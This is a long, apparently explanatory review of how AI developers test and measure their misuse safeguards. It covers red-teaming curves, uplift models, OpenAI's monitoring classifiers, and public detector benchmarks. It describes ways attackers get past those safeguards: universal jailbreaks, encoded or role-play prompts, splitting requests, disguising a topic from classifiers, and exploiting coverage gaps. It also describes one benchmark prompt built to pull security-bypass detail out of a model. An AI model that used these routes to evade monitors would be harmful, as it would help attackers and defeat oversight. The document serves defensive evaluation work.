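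Red-teamers can attempt the requests in any order, reword them, break them into parts, and piece together an answer from several conversations. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the unguarded model gives). For each red-teamer, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent evading safeguards. The curve rises slowly throughout if the red-teamer needs a new trick for every request, but if they find a universal jailbreak after 30 hours, it is flat until then and rises steeply afterward.

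The developer then adjusts the curves for measures that are awkward to test at the same time. Banning red-teamers would leave them less time to look for jailbreaks, so the developer instead tells them when they would have lost their accounts and adds a penalty to their time. To set the penalty, a separate red team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks and open a new account. If that takes three days, a red-teamer who triggers two bans has six days added. Experts adjust the figure for illegal methods that the red team can't use.

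During the test, the developer also updates the safeguards every 24 hours or after every three fulfilled requests, whichever comes first. Without these updates, a red-teamer with a universal jailbreak could get through the whole set of requests in an afternoon, whereas a real attacker can use only a few answers a day and might find the jailbreak fixed the next morning.

Finally, the developer combines the curves and extrapolates them to estimate, for any number of requests, how long an attacker would need to spend getting past the safeguards.

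### From the curve to expected harm

Sometimes the curve is enough. If evading the safeguards clearly takes longer than the assistant's answers would save, experts can conclude that the assistant is little use to an attacker. For less obvious cases, Clymer and colleagues propose an uplift model, which calculates expected harm as

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

Here, a is the number of attempts per year and D is the average damage from a successful attempt. The function f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to spend on an attempt, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t. The integral averages the chance of success over attackers with different amounts of patience.

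The developer needs p(t) for three situations. Experts estimate p_none, the chance of success without the assistant. Tests of dangerous capabilities help them estimate p_pre, the chance with an unguarded assistant. The developer then works out p_post, the chance with a guarded one, from the red-teaming results:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

Q is the number of requests an attacker makes per day with the unguarded assistant, so r requests take r/Q days. E(r) is the extra time needed to evade the safeguards for those requests. Under the equation, an attacker with the guarded assistant reaches the same point as one with the unguarded assistant, but E(r) days later. The delay reduces risk because some attackers give up before they get there.

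The uplift is the harm expected with the guarded assistant minus the harm expected with no assistant. (The paper prints p_pre in its formula for the case without an assistant. This appears to be a misprint for p_none, which it defines for that purpose.)

A developer can also use the model to estimate how quickly it would have to respond to a new jailbreak. In one simulation with example parameters, a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless, but the risk takes three months to pass the threshold because attackers still need time to carry out their projects. The hypothetical developer promises to improve the safeguards or restrict access within one month, so it would act in time. One month would be too slow if the jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days.

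The simulation assumes that a jailbroken assistant is as helpful as an unguarded one. This is a sensible precaution, since *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) advises developers not to base safety cases on the assumption that jailbreaks make a model's answers much worse.

### What happens if the request set has a gap

The experts choose the requests before any attack begins, and coverage affects the whole calculation through that choice. The following example uses invented numbers but applies the steps above.

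Suppose an attacker needs 40 answers. Finding each answer without AI takes four days, so the project takes 160 days. An unguarded assistant reduces this to one day per answer, or 40 days in all. The red team finds that getting past the safeguards adds two days per request. The developer multiplies this by 40, gets a delay of 80 days, and concludes that the project would take 120 days with the guarded assistant.

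But suppose the experts wrote requests for only half of the project. The other 20 requests look like ordinary technical work and fall outside the classifier's scope, so the assistant answers them freely. The attacker loses two days on only 20 requests, so the true delay is 40 days and the project takes 80 days.

Suppose also that half of attackers give up by day 40, half of the remainder by day 80, and so on, and that those who finish are equally likely to succeed whichever tools they used.

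| Situation | Days to finish | Attackers who last that long | Increase over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 160 | 6.25% | – |
| Unguarded assistant | 40 | 50% | 43.75 points |
| Guarded assistant, as estimated | 120 | 12.5% | 6.25 points |
| Guarded assistant, in fact | 80 | 25% | 18.75 points |

The estimated delay is twice the real delay, and the estimated uplift is a third of the real uplift. A developer with an uplift limit of 10 points would release the assistant, even though its real uplift is nearly twice that limit.

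In this example, two days per request is correct for the requests the red team had, and a larger or more skilled team wouldn't have discovered the other 20. If the set had included them, the red team could have fulfilled them almost immediately, and every curve would have begun with a jump. The method can therefore detect a coverage gap if the set includes the relevant requests, but a test like Anthropic's bounty can't, because Anthropic picked its eight questions from those the classifiers already block.

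Better robustness would make the estimate even more misleading. If evading the safeguards took ten days per request, the developer would calculate 40 + 400 = 440 days, much longer than the 160 days needed without AI, and conclude that the assistant was useless to attackers. But however robust the classifier was, an attacker could finish the project in 100 days by asking the assistant the 20 questions it answers freely (20 days) and researching the rest without AI (80 days).

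The uplift model excludes this strategy. It assumes that attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would to an unguarded assistant, and only spend longer on them. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of the model's six assumptions are false but say that developers can make all of them conservative. A developer could make this one conservative by counting, for each request, either the time needed to evade the safeguards or the time needed to find the answer elsewhere, whichever is shorter.

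### Who can judge whether the requests are representative

The safety case claims that the request set is representative of what users would ask for along the pathway. The only evidence it lists for this claim is "expert assessment", while it lists five pieces of evidence for the claim that the red team is competent and motivated. The imbalance is understandable, since a developer can check a contractor's record and pay but has no list of all the requests that real attackers would make.

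The paper advises developers to consult experts and use the results of uplift studies when writing the set of requests. It also advises them to keep the requests secret from the team that builds the safeguards, so that this team can't tune the classifier to the test. But secrecy doesn't help if the rules and the requests are based on the same threat model and so omit the same things, as could have happened with Anthropic's uplift trial.

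No single kind of expert can judge whether the set of requests is complete. A virologist can say whether it includes the hard steps of a known route, but may know little about how a novice would get stuck. Someone who has watched novices in a trial knows more about that, but only for the route the trial tested. An outside group that writes its own requests is less likely to repeat the developer's omissions. GovAI wants developers to report results on shared benchmarks, and SecureBio has built one for biology, which it describes in *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*.

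Red-teamers can reword requests, which solves part of the problem. A request counts as fulfilled if they obtain the information, whatever they asked, so the experts don't need to anticipate every wording. This matters because an attacker can split a task into questions that each look harmless, which is why *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) criticises safety tests that focus on openly harmful requests. In the AI Security Institute's tests on fraud, splitting requests this way drew more help from models than asking directly, although the answers were still of limited practical use. A red-teamer in the safety case can split requests too, but has no reason to look for information that isn't on the experts' list.

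When there are too many routes to harm to list, Clymer and colleagues suggest testing tasks that should be especially easy to get help with. For malware, the developer could choose a task very close to ordinary programming. The reasoning is that if attackers can't get help with that, they probably can't get help with more obviously malicious tasks either. This is plausible if a classifier's errors depend mainly on how innocent a request looks. But a classifier might block the chosen task because its training data included many similar examples, and miss a more dangerous task that the data didn't cover. Clymer and colleagues accept that developers would need experiments or expert judgement to justify the choice. For example, developers could make a wide sample of the other requests in plain terms and check that the classifier blocks them too.

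Substitute questions cause a related difficulty. A developer may want to give a red team less dangerous requests because the real ones could spread hazardous information. The paper says the developer should then justify the substitution, for example by showing that it trained the safeguards to refuse the substitutes as thoroughly as the originals. That makes the substitutes useful for testing robustness, but their block rate isn't evidence about coverage of the original pathway, because the developer made sure the safeguards would cover the substitutes.

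### How far the estimate depends on its inputs

Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". Estimated harm is proportional to both the number of attempts and the damage from each, so if experts overestimate either tenfold, the estimate will be ten times too high. A smaller error in estimating attackers' patience can matter almost as much. In the example above, half of the remaining attackers gave up every 40 days, and the developer estimated an uplift of 6.25 points. With the same red-teaming results, the estimate would be about 1.2 points if half gave up every 20 days, and about 10.4 points if half gave up every 80. The developer would release the assistant at 1.2 points but not at 10.4. There is little data on how long such people persist.

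Other estimates of expected harm have the same weakness. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) calculates the extra harm from a highly capable model under several release conditions and compares it with a limit of $1 billion a year. It treats the additional attempts that AI makes possible as a fraction of those that would happen anyway, so the result depends on how much harm one assumes without AI. It therefore repeats the calculation for baselines of $100 billion, $500 billion and $1 trillion.

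Estimating p_pre is difficult too, because a model's own test scores don't measure what a novice can do with it. Scale AI found that the best model working alone often did better than non-experts using models. A developer who relied on the model's scores would therefore probably overestimate the risk, which is the safer mistake, but wouldn't know by how much.

The paper recommends conservative values for uncertain inputs, but warns that too many of them would cause false alarms and burden developers unnecessarily. It leaves the right balance to future work. It still considers an uncertain model generally better than none, provided readers are cautious when the conclusion is sensitive to the model's details. This defence is reasonable because a developer without a model would still have to decide whether 50 hours is enough, and would make the same guesses without writing them down.

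The model may be more useful for comparing two versions of a safeguard than for estimating absolute harm. The number of attempts and the damage per success are the same for both versions, so errors in them don't affect the ratio between the two results. But if the request set omits requests that both versions freely answer, the comparison will exaggerate the more robust version's advantage.

Clymer and colleagues also say the argument is hard to justify when someone can cause significant harm with only a few requests. They leave open the problem of threats that move faster than the developer can respond.

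### Use of the method since 2025

No developer or evaluator appears to have published a safety case that follows the full method, from a request set to an estimate of expected harm. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cite the paper, but neither applies its method to a real system.

Parts of the method are in use. Anthropic's bounty, for example, keeps a red team working after release, as the paper recommends. The institute measures how long its red-teamers need to find a universal jailbreak, and CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance* reports that this time had risen from minutes in earlier tests. Such a figure could help construct a curve, but it doesn't include the requests an assistant answers without a jailbreak, and it doesn't measure how many attackers would give up before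 finding one.

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, estimate the dollar cost of finding a universal jailbreak. They use their tests to set only a minimum standard, and say a full safety case would also need deep risk modelling.

Outside assessments suggest that developers' published arguments are still incomplete. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* said that Anthropic and OpenAI had given decent evidence that their biology safeguards were robust, but not a full, valid safety case. In July 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* made no claims about the best combination of safeguards, because measuring their resilience to new attacks was still an active area of research. A year later GovAI wrote that there was still no agreed way to judge the effectiveness of safeguards against biological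 misuse.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* argues that work on safety cases for AI alignment departs from established practice in other industries, partly because it gives too little attention to managing hazards throughout a system's life. This criticism applies less to the example safety case, in which the developer keeps testing after release and restricts access if the estimated risk gets too high. But the continued testing is mostly a search for new jailbreaks, so the developer would also have to keep revising the request set to find new coverage gaps.

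## OpenAI's biology taxonomy and two-stage monitoring

Two months after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and runs code for its users. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's counterpart to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a model counts as "High" in biology and chemistry if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), which describes the launch's tests and safeguards, the company had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this. But OpenAI's earlier models were already close to the threshold, and the company thought several small improvements could together take a model over it. ChatGPT agent therefore became the first launch OpenAI treated as High in this domain.

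OpenAI published an outline of what it wanted to block and a recall figure for each stage of its monitoring, whereas Anthropic had published block rates for whole benchmarks. OpenAI's approach makes it easier to see where a harmful request could go undetected.

### From the threat model to the taxonomy

OpenAI's threat model has two pathways. In one, a novice acquires or creates a known biological threat and deploys it. In the other, an expert does the same and may also modify the agent. Only the novice pathway counts towards the High threshold, but OpenAI also addressed the expert pathway before launch because the specialists it consulted were concerned about it.

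OpenAI then worked with outside experts to write out how someone might obtain or modify a known respiratory virus, listing dozens of techniques across the phases of the project. It called a step critical if an attacker couldn't do without it, different kinds of attacker commonly needed it, and AI could play a central part in completing it. OpenAI concluded, much as Anthropic had, that an attacker would have to keep using the model for weeks or months.

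From this work came a taxonomy, which OpenAI used to train the model, to build the monitor and to pick out accounts for human review. Its most important classes are these:

| Class | What it contains | Ordinary users | Vetted users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weaponization | Help with real weapons processes that is unlikely to have any legitimate use, such as evading the screening of DNA orders | Blocked | Blocked |
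| High-risk dual use | Help that meaningfully advances the design, modification, growth, stabilisation or deployment of a self-replicating biological agent | Blocked | Allowed |
| Low-risk dual use | General explanations that wouldn't directly enable anyone to do laboratory work or obtain materials | Allowed | Allowed |

Blocking weaponization requests barely affects legitimate users. Blocking the high-risk class affects them much more, because it includes work on vaccines and drugs. OpenAI blocks it anyway, since the critical steps in its threat model are mostly work that legitimate virologists also do. The boundary between the high-risk and low-risk classes depends on how usable the help is, so a user can learn how viruses spread between cells but can't get a working protocol for growing a virus.

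Vetted users are customers in a trusted access programme that OpenAI was still building in July 2025. OpenAI planned to consider each applicant's biosafety, security controls and intended use before allowing detailed answers on dual-use topics. Its *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a later, stricter arrangement in which an entire model for biology research is available only to trusted organisations.

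The published classes leave it unclear whether the taxonomy covers toxins and chemical weapons. Neither replicates, so the high-risk definition doesn't cover them. The full taxonomy may well include toxins elsewhere, since OpenAI lists only the main classes and used a toxin in one of its own tests. The gap for chemical weapons is harder to explain, because OpenAI treated the launch as High in both biology and chemistry, but the monitor's first check was for biology alone. OpenAI said it focused its capability tests on biological threats because they could be more severe. The safeguards against a plain question about a chemical weapon were presumably the model's own refusal training and OpenAI's general usage monitoring.

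OpenAI's list of vulnerabilities that an attacker might exploit includes "incomplete policy coverage" alongside jailbreaks and the use of several accounts.

### How the monitor sorts a conversation

A fast topic classifier first determines whether the content concerns biology. If it does, a reasoning monitor, which is a language model, determines which class of the taxonomy a response falls into and therefore whether the user may see it. The system runs on all of the agent's traffic, scanning the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools, and the final answer.

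In the school example from the first section, the topic classifier would flag every conversation about essays, and the reasoning monitor would then classify each one as a request for advice or for a finished essay.

Anthropic's later cascade also starts with a check that takes little compute, but its probe scores how harmful an exchange looks, while OpenAI's classifier identifies only the topic. OpenAI's approach has an advantage when someone disguises a dangerous request as ordinary research, because ordinary biology research also goes to the reasoning monitor. To avoid that monitor, an attacker has to hide that the conversation is about biology.

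OpenAI tested the topic classifier on prompts and answers distributed like real traffic. The labels, biology or not biology, were synthetic, presumably assigned by another model. OpenAI set the threshold so that recall would be at least 0.95, and measured 0.960. Precision, the share of flagged items that were about biology, was 0.737.

The reasoning monitor's test set was deliberately hard, including jailbreaks that had got past an earlier version of the monitor and cases near the boundary between high-risk and low-risk dual use. Biology experts labelled each example by hand. On this set, the monitor had a recall of 0.838 and a precision of 0.647.

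The 0.838 figure combines robustness, which the old jailbreaks test, with coverage, which the borderline cases test if they are plain requests. A monitor that is good at one and poor at the other could get the same score.

### Why a missed topic is lost for good

Suppose users send 1,000 harmful biology requests and the published recall figures apply to them. The topic classifier flags 960 and misses 40. The flagged requests go to the reasoning monitor, which catches 83.8% of them, or about 804, and misses about 156. In total, about 196 requests get through.

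If OpenAI made the reasoning monitor perfect, it would catch the 156 harmful requests it misses, but the 40 that never reach it would still get through. In general, if the topic classifier has recall *t* on harmful requests and the reasoning monitor has recall *m* on those it receives, the system catches a fraction *t* × *m* of them, which can't be more than *t*. In this example, a perfect topic classifier would help less, since 162 requests would still get through, so the reasoning monitor is the better one to improve first.

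The product, about 80%, isn't an estimate of how the system performs in practice. The topic classifier's 0.960 is its recall on all biology content, and a detailed request about growing a virus is probably easier to recognise as biology than a passing remark about vitamins. An attacker who disguises the subject would lower that recall. The reasoning monitor probably does better on ordinary requests than on a test set full of its predecessor's mistakes.

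The system also scans each exchange more than once. If the topic classifier misses a question, a later scan may catch the exchange because the answer usually contains more technical vocabulary. If two scans each missed 4% of requests independently, both would miss 1.6 in 1,000. Their misses are unlikely to be independent, though, because a disguise that works on the question often carries over into the answer.

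The model's own training is a further layer. In OpenAI's tests without the monitor, the model responded safely to 87.9% of prompts that biologists had written to elicit unsafe responses, and to 96.9% of a filtered sample of risky prompts resembling real traffic. An attacker has to get past both the model and the monitor, but their failure rates should not be multiplied, because a prompt that gets past one language model may be more likely than average to get past another.

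### What red-teamers found

OpenAI recruited 16 experienced red-teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety to attack an early version of the full system. They made 179 submissions, of which they considered 110 unsafe and 69 safe but worth reviewing, including 25 in which the model had refused too much. Sixteen submissions exceeded OpenAI's internal thresholds for biological risk. For each of these, OpenAI either fixed the problem or decided after manual review that its policy allowed the content.

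It would be useful to know how many of the 16 fell into the second group. Those answers were within the rules but scored as risky on a rubric drawn from OpenAI's own threat model. Either the rubric scored harmless detail too highly, or the taxonomy permitted something it should have blocked, which would be a coverage gap.

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, spent 40 hours over two weeks testing the system and found three vulnerabilities, each of which bypassed some but not all layers of defence. It warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, which could become a single point of failure. It still thought the agent was more resistant to biological jailbreaks than comparable models it had tested.

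The AI Security Institute got further, finding seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. Its four rounds of testing and patching began on an older model with earlier safeguards. The testers could read OpenAI's policy and the monitor's reasoning, so they could find weaknesses much more easily than an ordinary attacker could. OpenAI patched all seven and planned to give the institute the updated system for further testing. Because OpenAI supplied the queries, the results concern robustness, as do those of Anthropic's bounty.

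OpenAI also tested whether the guarded agent helped novices. People without a biology background took two 60-minute quizzes about producing a biological agent, one with ordinary internet resources and one with ChatGPT agent as well. On the quiz about abrin, a plant toxin, the average score was 44.7% without ChatGPT agent and 50.5% with it. On the anthrax quiz, the scores were 37.8% and 36.9%. OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect of 0.6 standard deviations. Tests of whether the effects exceeded that size gave p-values of 0.95 and 0.99, which suggests that they were smaller. A modest benefit remains possible, especially for abrin.

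### How OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient

The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, found that the agent's safeguards met this standard, basing its finding on a longer report that the company keeps confidential. The public summary includes no counterpart to the harm threshold *T* in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, and no estimate of the remaining risk.

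OpenAI's central claim is that with the safeguards in place "users cannot cause severe harm via the pathways described in our threat model". It doesn't rule out someone finding a universal jailbreak, but argues that finding one will be hard, that people who try may lose their accounts, and that its bounty and monitoring of social media will let it discover and fix public jailbreaks before an attacker has had the weeks or months needed to make a weapon. To test its account bans, OpenAI sent two days of red-team traffic through its normal enforcement process, which flagged every active red-teamer for review. This was an easy test because red-teamers send far more suspicious requests than a careful attacker would.

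The claim depends on the list of pathways being complete, and OpenAI names coverage as one of the remaining risks. Experts disagree about which dual-use content is dangerous, so the policy may let some high-risk material through. OpenAI considers this acceptable because its policy is more likely to block too much than too little. That reasoning is plausible for topics near the boundary OpenAI drew, but not for topics it left out altogether.

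Another remaining risk is that a user could collect individually harmless answers over many sessions and combine them. OpenAI thinks this risk is low and cites the novice quizzes. But the quizzes lasted only an hour, and the threat model is someone who persists for weeks, so they are weak evidence about this risk.

### From biology to cybersecurity in 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) states that the model has the same biology safeguards as OpenAI's other recent models. For hacking, OpenAI used the same two-stage monitoring design, with a new threat model and taxonomy.

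The threat model concerns sustained campaigns, such as espionage or disruption with large financial consequences. OpenAI distinguishes these from "conventional cyber abuse", such as phishing, basic malware and opportunistic ransomware. The taxonomy again has three main classes (Anthropic later used four for Claude Fable 5). Low-risk dual use covers educational and legitimate security work that could plausibly support an attack. High-risk dual use includes complex exploitation techniques, large-scale scanning, and vulnerability research by AI agents. Harmful actions are unauthorised or destructive acts on other people's systems, such as stealing credentials or deploying malware.

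In biology, OpenAI blocked the high-risk class for everyone outside the trusted access programme, but with GPT-5.3-Codex, anyone who logged in could use high-risk cyber capabilities by default. Only those who used them often had to verify their identity, through Trusted Access for Cyber, and even verified users could lose access if they kept seeking harmful actions. When the monitor flagged a conversation, the system might record it against the account or, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, send the traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. For cyber, recall is often the share of risky activity that OpenAI notices, which can be much higher than the share it stops.

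OpenAI set the topic classifier's threshold to catch at least 90% of cybersecurity content, compared with 95% for biology the year before. On a hard test set built like the biology one, the reasoning monitor caught 77.8% of high-risk or harmful prompts and 88.8% of high-risk or harmful responses. Precision was only 37.1% for prompts and 24.1% for responses, so about three in four flagged responses were false alarms. False alarms are easier to tolerate when a flag leads to a weaker model or a note on an account than when it leads to a refusal.

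Red-teamers spent 3,526 hours testing the cyber monitor in two campaigns, using earlier models in place of GPT-5.3-Codex. In one campaign, participants spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks and found six that worked on all six test prompts and 14 that worked on at least four. OpenAI said it would fix the jailbreaks but decided they were no reason to delay the launch, given their type and the other safeguards around the monitor. The other campaign tested whether the monitor labelled output correctly under OpenAI's cyber policy.

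A month later, in the card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI kept the same threat model and taxonomy but stopped sending cyber traffic to a weaker model. It began blocking individual messages for customers under zero data retention, meaning OpenAI doesn't keep their conversations, unless they belonged to Trusted Access for Cyber. For other customers, it relied on monitoring and later action against accounts. The difference makes sense because it is hard to judge an account by its history without keeping a record of it. The card reports that the model's own training produced safe responses to 97.8% of difficult prompts from real traffic, but it doesn't report the monitor's recall.

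### The scope and figures for GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is the first model OpenAI rates "Critical" in cybersecurity, the level above High. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a threat model with three catastrophic scenarios: a self-spreading exploit for widely used software, an attack on industrial or other critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the financial system costing billions of dollars. It also covers harmful actions the model takes without being asked.

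The monitor now blocks some high-risk work for ordinary users, including large-scale vulnerability research by agents and the development of chained exploits. In biology and chemistry, the restrictions extend to improving methods for growing or modifying a toxin, which the main classes published in 2025 didn't mention.

The exemption for verified defenders is called Daybreak Blue. Before the launch, OpenAI announced that Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities would go first to a group of testers and then to Daybreak Blue users. Defenders use proof-of-concept exploits to check that a flaw is real. According to the Astra card, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that require writing one under standard access and 92% under Daybreak Blue. For simulated attacks of the kind that security teams run on their own systems, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. On a separate set of arbitrary cyber requests,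 Astra fully completed only 3.5% even with the exemption.

OpenAI can also tighten the scope for accounts it considers risky by using a version of the model trained to refuse most dual-use cyber requests. A coverage figure for Astra therefore needs to specify the kind of user, because the same request may be in scope for one account and permitted for another. The arrangement also gives attackers a reason to steal verified accounts. OpenAI includes compromised trusted identities in its threat model and requires stronger account security from individual members.

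Astra's monitor partly addresses missed topics by using several topic classifiers, some of which work from the model's internal activations instead of the text. A conversation now goes to the reasoning monitor if any of them flags it. OpenAI also evaluated the two stages together, so the result accounts for harmful requests that the topic classifiers miss. OpenAI describes the reasoning monitor as about as good as GPT-5.5's.

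The robustness results are better than in earlier cards. Tested without its monitor, Astra refused 97.3% of jailbreak prompts on high-risk biology and 91.5% on cybersecurity, compared with 5.8% and 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison exaggerates the improvement because OpenAI generated the prompts to defeat its earlier models. Four private red-teaming organisations tested the system with its safeguards on and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria, but OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits. The company says it has put mitigations in place for those.

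The most informative figure on coverage comes from an outside group, SecureBio, which ran its own set of biology requests, BioTIER, on a safeguarded version of Astra. The system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while the share of harmless requests it allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%. On OpenAI's own tests, the model alone had responded safely to 99.8% of severe biology prompts and 97% of dual-use ones. Some of the difference may come from requests that OpenAI permits on purpose and SecureBio would not, and some may come from misses. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it also noted that the answers a system does give can vary a good deal in risk.

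## Public tests that vary harm and disguise separately

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly tested their own safeguards, on questions they chose or commissioned. Two public tests from 2025 were run by groups that did not make the products they tested. A French team tested commercial misuse detectors, which businesses install to screen messages sent to a chatbot. Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations, tested language models with a benchmark called FORTRESS.

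### A grid of harm and disguise

*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025), from the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA in Paris, sorts prompts by harm (harmless, borderline or harmful) and by whether they ask plainly or through a jailbreak. Without the borderline prompts, this gives four groups, and the share of prompts a detector flags means something different in each.

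| | Plain wording | Jailbreak wording |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Recall on plain requests, which is part of coverage | Robustness to known jailbreaks |
| Harmless request | Ordinary false positives | How far the detector reacts to the disguise alone |

The team collected 990 plain prompts, 330 at each level of harm. The harmful ones included 30 from each of 11 categories, such as fraud, hacking and weapons of mass destruction. The team then made over 5,000 jailbreak versions of them. Some changed the text, for example by encoding it, and others put the request inside a role-play or a story. For a small number, a language model repeatedly rewrote the request to get past a target model.

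The team ran the full test on five specialised products. Unlike the other four, NVIDIA's NeMo passes each prompt, along with detailed instructions, to a general language model, GPT-3.5 by default. For comparison, the team gave six general models a few lines of instructions to output 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one. The experiments took place in January and February 2025, and developers have since replaced those models.

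| Detector | Harmful, plain: flagged | Harmful, jailbreak: flagged | Harmless, plain: flagged | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% | 0.926 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% | 0.890 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 76.4% | 60.5% | 0.7% | 0.839 |
| NeMo | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% | 0.820 |
| Lakera Guard | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% | 0.810 |
| LLM Guard | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% | 0.700 |
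| LangKit | 23.6% | 54.9% | 6.3% | 0.665 |
| Prompt Guard | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% | 0.646 |

(The paper prints the headings of the first two columns of figures the other way round. This appears to be a mistake, because its breakdown by type of harm shows LLM Guard catching almost no plain requests.)

All six general models scored higher overall than the specialised products. Mariaccia and colleagues called this a "bitter lesson", a phrase AI researchers use when general methods with more computing power beat specialised ones. GPT-4 may have had a slight advantage because it did the first round of labelling, although people reviewed the harmful and borderline labels.

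The overall score gives a quarter of its weight to each of the two kinds of harmful prompt and half to avoiding false positives. A detector that flags nothing therefore scores 0.5, as does one that flags everything. LLM Guard scored 0.7 while missing almost every plainly worded harmful request, so a buyer who looked only at the overall score wouldn't have noticed the problem.

### What a missed plain request means

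LLM Guard flagged four in five harmful jailbreak prompts, so a robustness test alone would have made it look fairly good. But an attacker had no reason to use a jailbreak, because the plain request would almost certainly get through, while the disguise triggered the detector. LLM Guard is an extreme case of a disguise backfiring, which Maple and colleagues had warned could happen.

A blog post about the work, also titled *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, explains that some detectors flagged anything inside a jailbreak template, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe. They had learned to recognise templates, so their score on harmful jailbreak prompts is weak evidence that they recognised harm or would catch new jailbreaks. LLM Guard caught sophisticated jailbreaks that resembled familiar ones but missed every request in some simple encodings.

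These misses could be due to limited scope or poor recall. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard specialise in detecting jailbreaks and related attacks, so their developers could argue that plain harmful requests were out of scope. Mariaccia and colleagues respond that a real misuse filter has to handle all kinds of threats, and they encourage developers to state their scope clearly. A business that relies on such a tool as its only safeguard is equally exposed whatever the reason for the misses.

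Lakera Guard is also meant to detect harmful content, so its misses are harder to explain by scope. It missed 11 of the 30 plain prompts about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Meta's Llama Guard 4, a content moderation model that was tested only on the plain prompts, missed nine.

The six general models caught all 30 requests. This is a good result, but the sample is small, and a detector that misses one such request in ten would still catch all 30 about 4% of the time. The same models flagged at most 30% of the harmful prompts in a category called "expert advice", presumably because they apply a narrower definition of harm than the test does. Average detection rates therefore depend partly on which categories the test's designers include.

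The team also compared whether general models classified prompts as harmful with how they responded to them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was inconsistent on about 30% of prompts and Mistral Large on over half, either answering prompts it rated harmful or refusing ones it rated harmless. Checking prompts for harm in a separate step can therefore help even if the same model does the checking.

### The 2026 retest

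*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 detectors from 17 developers, including general models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. On plain requests, the best specialised detectors had caught up with the best general models. Qwen3Guard flagged 94.9% of harmful prompts and no harmless ones, while the best general model, gpt-oss-120b, flagged 93.5% of harmful prompts and 0.3% of harmless ones. The difference in detection was not statistically significant, and specialised detectors were typically about five times faster.

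Part of this change comes from a fairer comparison. The team ran each specialised detector only on its main task, so most jailbreak detectors weren't tested on the plain requests that their counterparts had handled poorly in 2025. The prompts also excluded borderline content.

Unlike the 2025 score, the retest counted false positives on harmless requests in jailbreak wording. Lakera Guard flagged 95.3% of harmful prompts in the jailbreak tests, the highest rate of any detector, but it also flagged 81.9% of the harmless ones. GPT-5.4 flagged 86.4% of the harmful prompts and 12.5% of the harmless ones, so it was much better at distinguishing the two. The median false positive rate was 50.4% for specialised jailbreak detectors and 14.2% for general models.

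Newer general models improved mostly by raising fewer false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected about as many harmful jailbreak prompts as Sonnet 4.5 (77.7% against 76.6%), but its false positive rate fell from 25.6% to 14.4%. Most detectors still missed prompts disguised in one particular way, with a median detection rate of 11.6%. The two specialised detectors that caught these prompts also flagged most harmless prompts in the same form.

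Waibl and colleagues also found a flaw in their first run. A small Mistral model detected about 97% of harmful plain prompts, well ahead of the other detectors, but an uncensored Mistral model had written many of those prompts. When a different model paraphrased them, the Mistral detector's score fell to 94% and no other score changed much. The detector had apparently responded to a related model's writing style. Developers who use one model to write both the training examples and the test questions for a classifier could overestimate its recall for a similar reason.

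### How FORTRESS scores an answer

Knight, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *FORTRESS*, tested whole models instead of separate detectors. The public part of the benchmark has 500 adversarial prompts, each with a harmless counterpart:

| Domain | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons | 180 |
| Political violence and terrorism | 132 |
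| Criminal and financial activities | 188 |

Scale AI based these categories on US and international law, including the Chemical Weapons Convention, so the benchmark's scope doesn't come from any one developer's threat model.

Experienced red-teamers wrote the adversarial prompts in March and April 2025 while probing models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and other developers. They split their work roughly evenly among the developers so that the prompts wouldn't exploit the weaknesses of only one company's models. One prompt asks for a retelling of a 1950 robbery with modern technology, including how the robbers defeat the security systems. Its harmless counterpart asks for an account of the original robbery.

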